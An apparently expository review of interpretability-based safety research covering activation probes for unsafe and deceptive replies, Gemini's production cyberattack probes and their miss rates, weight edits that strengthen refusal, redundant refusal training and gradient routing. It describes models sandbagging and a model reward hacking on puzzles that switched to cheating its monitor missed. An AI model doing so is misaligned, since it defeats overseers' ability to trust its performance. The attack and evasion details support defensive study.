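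The evidence is mixed on whether local sparsity makes this possible. Averaged over the five larger models, the Gaussian mixture scored 0.903 and the simpler version 0.904. A version that learned separate features for each cluster scored 0.909, but one that chose the most frequently active features in each cluster scored 0.790. Restricting the features raised the score by 0.119 in GPT-oss and 0.090 in Gemma, and made little difference in the other four models.

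In practice, the method also needs some unsafe examples, because the researchers chose the number of clusters and features by ranking score. That choice can greatly affect the score. With 100 clusters in Qwen3 8B, the score was 0.378 when they kept 50 features and 0.915 when they kept 200.

A more serious problem for deployment is that unfamiliar text is often harmless. Chen and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe replies, then tested it on two new harmless datasets. The simpler version flagged between 12% and 92% of the examples, depending on the model.

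Adjusting the scores separately in each cluster reduced this to at most 4.1% and raised the ranking scores to between 0.962 and 0.986. The adjustment used 1% of the unsafe data, which is still about 3,100 labelled examples, and 1% of the new harmless data. It has not been tested on a harmless dataset that wasn't used for calibration.

### Choosing a subspace for deception

If a full-vector probe learns incidental cues, restricting its input may help. Yoo and Skapars tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on 231 replies from roleplays in which the model could lie, then evaluated them on three other datasets. In two, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

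They first found the 100 perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the roleplay activations varied most. They then chose the 8 to 15 dimensions by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the probe on the target dataset.

The researchers also tried choosing components without target data. They gave another language model, GPT-5-mini, the text that activated each component most and least, and asked how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. Nineteen components received 6 out of 10, the highest score given, in both runs. Some of these separated denials from admissions.

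| Dataset | Whole vector | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with target labels | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

For the trader's answers to a direct question, the whole-vector probe already scored 0.874, so there was less room for improvement.

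The result for the trading report is encouraging because the descriptions closed most of the gap without labelled target data. The sandbagging result suggests this will not always work. The researchers compared the 19 components with the 19 largest and with the remaining 81, but not with random sets of 19. They also used only one model and one source of training examples.

The experiment shows that training a probe on a narrower choice of inputs can produce a better single direction. Each restricted probe still reads only one direction, so the experiment does not show that a monitor needs several separate deception scores.

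### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which focused on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in that study read whole activation vectors from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests also included known jailbreaks, attacks rewritten as stories by another model, and long prompts with an attack hidden among code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

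The next table gives error rates in percent for five of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to classify each prompt. The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
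|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 2.38 |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
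| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 2.04 |

The two linear probes learn a direction in the same way and differ only in how they combine tokens. Averaging fails on long prompts because most tokens carry no signal. If an attack takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, averaging divides its effect by 9,000.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would trigger at least one.

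An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The probes in the study first passed the activations through a small nonlinear network. Applying a probe to windows of ten tokens and taking the highest score worked well on long attacks. Training on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. For this problem, how a monitor combined tokens mattered more than how many directions it used at each token.

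Kramár and colleagues selected the ten-token version for further tests. Its weighted error was 2.64%, but it missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of those rewritten as stories. Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks.

Probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model monitor, so the researchers used a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model, Flash, for the uncertain ones. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars overlapped. The study covered only prompts, not replies, and did not test monitors that read a few chosen neurons.

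### Why the useful units change

In the earlier example, neuron A responds to both harm and code. On a dataset without code, A is enough to detect harm. On a dataset where only some requests contain code, the monitor also needs neuron B, because a harmless coding request raises A by 3 while a harmful request without code raises it by only 2. The monitor needs this extra neuron even though the representation of harm is the same on both datasets.

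In Yoo and Skapars' selections, five components helped on two of the three target datasets, and none helped on all three. Only two of the 15 most heavily weighted components in the roleplay probe appeared in any of the selections.

The right threshold can also change. When Cavus and colleagues applied a hallucination probe for biomedical questions to general trivia, it still had a ranking score of 0.626. But at its original threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false answers) was 50.2%, almost exactly chance.

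The number of useful neurons can depend on when in a reply the monitor reads them. In Qwen3 1.7B, Ke and colleagues could predict an unnecessary tool call from 38 neurons at the end of the model's reasoning. A hundred tokens earlier, the detector used 714 neurons and was less accurate. Training can also shift the signals a monitor reads, especially if it rewards the model for avoiding flags.

### Why sparseness does not predict performance

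A sparseness index doesn't measure how large a signal is relative to the noise. Suppose one concept shifts a single neuron by 1 standard deviation, and another shifts 100 neurons by 0.3 standard deviations each. Their effective numbers are 1 and 100. A monitor that reads the single neuron has a ranking score of 0.76. A monitor that averages the 100 neurons scores 0.98 if the noise is independent but only 0.74 if the noise correlation is 0.1, even though the effective number is 100 in both cases.

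Chen and colleagues also found no simple relationship between the number of active features and the ranking score. When they retrained the SAE for Llama 3 8B so that an average of 66, 58, 22 or 9 features were active per reply, the ranking scores were 0.936, 0.861, 0.858 and 0.910 respectively. This comparison favours the first SAE because the researchers had chosen the other settings for it.

Counting active features can also miss the difference between safe and unsafe replies. Within a typical cluster, both kinds of reply activated almost the same subset of the features the method kept, with an overlap of at least 94% in every model. They differed in how strongly they activated those features.

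## What each answer implies for editing

Unlike a monitor, an edit alters the model's weights. A good edit changes the target behaviour without affecting other behaviour, and its effect persists through later training.

The standard tests for the first two conditions come from factual editing, in which researchers replace one fact in a model with another. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model say that Paris is in Italy. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) scores such edits in three ways. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so going from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The paraphrase score is the same calculation for reworded prompts, such as "Paris is situated in". The neighbourhood score falls if answers about similar subjects, such as Marseille, also change.

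A test that checks only the model's top answer can miss side effects. If an edit raises the probability that Marseille is in Italy from 0 to 0.3, the neighbourhood score drops to 0.7, but the top answer is still "France". Similarly, in *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, the usual locality measure gave identical scores in every comparison and didn't detect real differences between methods.

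Stronger edits tend to have larger side effects, so side effects can be compared fairly only between equally effective edits. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) adjusts the strength of each edit until they are equally effective, then measures how much the model's predictions change where the edited unit is inactive. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), repeated edits can also undo earlier ones, disrupt other knowledge and weaken safety behaviour, even when each edit looks successful.

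None of these scores shows whether an edit lasts. Researchers can test that by measuring how much further training it takes to bring the old behaviour back. Weight pruning did poorly on this test, since brief fine-tuning largely restored harmful output.

### What each view predicts

If only a few neurons or weights produce a behaviour, editing them should be enough to change it, and side effects should be small because the rest of the model stays the same. If other components also contribute, the edit will be incomplete, and later training can strengthen the parts that remain.

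If a concept is one direction, an edit to it can take few numbers to describe and still change many weights. A rank-one edit to an MLP output matrix in Llama 3.1 8B takes 18,432 numbers to describe, with 4,096 for the direction it writes and 14,336 for the pattern of neuron activity that triggers it, but it can change all 59 million weights in the matrix. It also affects anything else that uses the same direction or pattern. LEACE removes the linearly detectable information about a two-class concept with a single rank-one edit, but specific forms of the concept may survive.

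If many directions represent a concept, further training on varied examples is the natural choice, because it can adjust every component that contributes. But it gives developers less control over what else changes.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues tested the seemingly obvious approach of finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there, using 652 facts that GPT-J 6B already knew.

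They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered this to 0.001. They then patched in activations from the clean run, a few layers at a time, to see where this restored the answer. Separately, they edited each fact at nine different layers using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP output matrix.

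The tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

ROME is less sensitive to the choice of layer than the 94.7% figure implies. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer. The high figure also means there is little variance left for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

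Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. Suppose layers 5 to 10 together add 3 to the strength of "France". An edit at layer 15 that adds 5 to "Italy" can change the answer without changing those earlier layers. So a successful edit at some location does not show that the fact was stored there.

Newer studies have mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Edits again worked at many layers, and best in the early and middle ones. By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits were better and more specific at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. This may be compatible with what Hase and colleagues found, because the audio study compared average effects at different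 locations, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing one fact shows where to edit that fact.

Even ordinary training can change weights most in some layers and representations most in others. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) found that the layers whose organization shifted most after training for reasoning were not the ones whose weights changed most.

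### Strengthening detection or refusal

For safety, the corresponding choice is whether to strengthen the parts that detect harm or the parts that produce a refusal. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tried both in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The experiment used pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model". Detection heads are attention heads that attend much more to the harmful word than to its replacement. Refusal heads and safety neurons are the heads and neurons that write most strongly along the refusal direction while the model refuses.

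The edit doubles the output weights of the top 3% of each kind of head and multiplies those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. In Llama 3 8B, that would be about 31 heads of each kind and 4,600 neurons, or roughly 0.6% of all weights. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a safe response under two automated jailbreaks, averaged here over the six models.

| Components strengthened | GCG attack | ADV-LLM attack |
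|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 9% |
| Detection heads | 66% | 36% |
| Refusal heads | 64% | 29% |
| Safety neurons | 72% | 34% |
| Both kinds of head | 75% | 50% |
| All three | 86% | 56% |

No single stage was clearly the best place to intervene. Combinations worked better on average, but there were exceptions. In Llama 3, adding the neurons to an intervention on the two kinds of head cut the rate under ADV-LLM from 89% to 27%.

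The GCG attacks in the table targeted the original models. Chu and colleagues then permanently applied the best edit for each model and generated new attacks against the edited versions. The average rate of safe responses rose from 43% to about 70%, though Guanaco, the weakest model, reached only 18%.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by about 2 percentage points, but Qwen2.5 lost nearly 8 points on a test of physical reasoning. Llama 2 also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Five of the six models refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal, but Mistral's refusal rate rose from 32% to 48%. Scaling too strongly reversed the benefit, and in one setting it reduced Llama 3's rate of safe responses to 8%.

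In three of the models, 98% of responses under GCG attack were safe after the edit, compared with 83% when the refusal direction was added while the model ran. This may be a reason to adjust many components rather than push along one direction. But Chu and colleagues did not match the two methods for side effects, so the added direction may have been too weak. They also did not test whether the edit survives further training.

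### Carrying refusals into other languages

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, found that the neurons that respond to harmful requests in English overlap less with those for such languages. Amplifying the English neurons helped, but unevenly. Their edit instead changes the input weights of these neurons so that a harmful request in Bengali, for example, produces activity more like its English equivalent. It chooses the change Δ that minimizes

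‖*X*Δ − *D*‖² + *γ*‖*X*ₛΔ‖² + *λ*‖Δ‖²

Here *X* contains the inputs to the neurons on harmful requests in other languages, *D* is the gap between the neurons' current activity and the English target, and *X*ₛ contains the inputs on harmless requests. The first term closes the gap, the second limits side effects and the third keeps the change small. The equation has an exact solution, so the method needs no training.

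The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, averaged here over eight languages. MPO is an existing method that trains models for multilingual safety.

| Model | Original | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

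The edit did better than MPO in the Llama models and worse in the Qwen models. Scores on maths and general knowledge fell by less than half a point, except for a 2.3-point drop in general knowledge in Qwen2.5 3B. The gains were uneven across languages. Unsafe replies in Hebrew increased in both Llama models, and the smaller one still gave unsafe replies to 144 of 313 requests in Bengali, down from 179.

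Liang and colleagues do not state what fraction of the model they changed. They cite earlier estimates that safety depends on under 1% of parameters, but they select neurons by thresholds rather than choosing a fixed number. To pass one threshold, a neuron's response to harm must be more than two standard deviations above its layer's average. If responses were normally distributed, about 2.3% of neurons would pass that threshold alone.

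The exact choice of neurons may not matter much. Choosing them with a probe instead reduced unsafe replies from Llama 3.2 1B to 14.9%, lower than with the original selection method. Limiting the edit to rank 4 also worked about as well as allowing rank 512. The edit fits both of the simpler views, since it changes a limited set of neurons along only a few directions. But the experiments did not include random neurons, so the edit's success is weak evidence that the chosen ones are special.

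### Concentration and redundancy

If safety behaviour depends on a few components, developers can inspect and repair them, but damage to them can disable that behaviour. When Chu and colleagues removed the 1% of components they had ranked highest, Llama 3's rate of safe responses under attack fell from 75% to 2%. Llama 2 depended less on its top 1%, and its rate fell from 54% to 40%.

Training can make refusal more redundant. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that switches off the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal. At each step, it also switches off a random 15% of the other neurons' activations so that refusal cannot come to depend on a new small group. The model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones under these conditions, and all the neurons are active again after training.

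The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests succeeded before and after the most damaging of the researchers' main pruning tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, intact | Damaged | Llama 8B, intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 279 | 0 | 221 |
| Ordinary safety training | 0 | 245 | 1 | 142 |
| SafeNeuron, an earlier defence | 0 | 183 | 0 | 54 |
| Distributed training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

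A standard safety test would not have revealed the difference, because all the Llama versions were almost perfectly safe when intact. Further safety training does not by itself make refusal redundant. The distributed versions did at least as well as the originals on general benchmarks, although the training on harmless examples may have helped.

Making refusal redundant can interfere with other learning. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but repeats the search for important neurons as refusal moves to new ones. While a Llama model was being fine-tuned on another task, the safety and task updates often pointed in conflicting directions. The method removes the conflicting part from one of the two updates, chosen at random.

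Redundancy also makes a behaviour harder to remove or correct. Suppose any one of ten components is enough to produce a behaviour, and an edit independently has a 90% chance of finding and disabling each one. The edit will disable all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This redundancy protects a refusal mechanism, but it is a problem if the behaviour is an unwanted habit or draws on dangerous knowledge. Developers may therefore want safeguards to be redundant and hazardous capabilities to be concentrated.

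### Training that chooses where knowledge goes

Developers can decide before training where dangerous knowledge will go in a model, instead of searching for it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that control which training examples update which parts of a network. After training, developers can delete the part reserved for unwanted knowledge.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a version called selective gradient masking to a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only these parts. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved parts so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. All remaining text updated the whole model.

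Deleting the reserved parts had a lasting effect. Restoring the original performance on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. Undoing the effect of RMU, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model, took only 13 million tokens. The deletion method made training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

The method also tolerates missing labels. In a separate experiment on removing Spanish, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Once the reserved parts specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mainly updates them too, an effect called absorption. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they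 predicted text, not whether they could help with anything dangerous.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate module of neurons for each sensitive subject, including virology and cybersecurity. Switching modules on or off made one 800-million-parameter model perform much like five models trained on differently filtered data. When only half the data was labeled, the method removed knowledge better than filtering did. Larger models still performed better in absolute terms on the removed subjects. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in production.

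Routing can also isolate a behaviour that emerges during reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways, only one of which their monitor could detect. Penalizing detected cheating taught the model to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. The researchers instead let detected cheating update only a removable set of added neurons. The model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before they deleted these neurons and almost never afterwards. After the deletion, the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

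This experiment doesn't show that the removable neurons would absorb undetected cheating, because the model never learned to cheat that way. The detectable way of cheating already earned full reward. In some of Ward and colleagues' tests on a 135-million-parameter model, undetected cheating did occur throughout training, and deleting the added neurons still reduced it. However, their method often improved performance on the intended task less than a penalty did, possibly because some useful learning also went into the deleted neurons.
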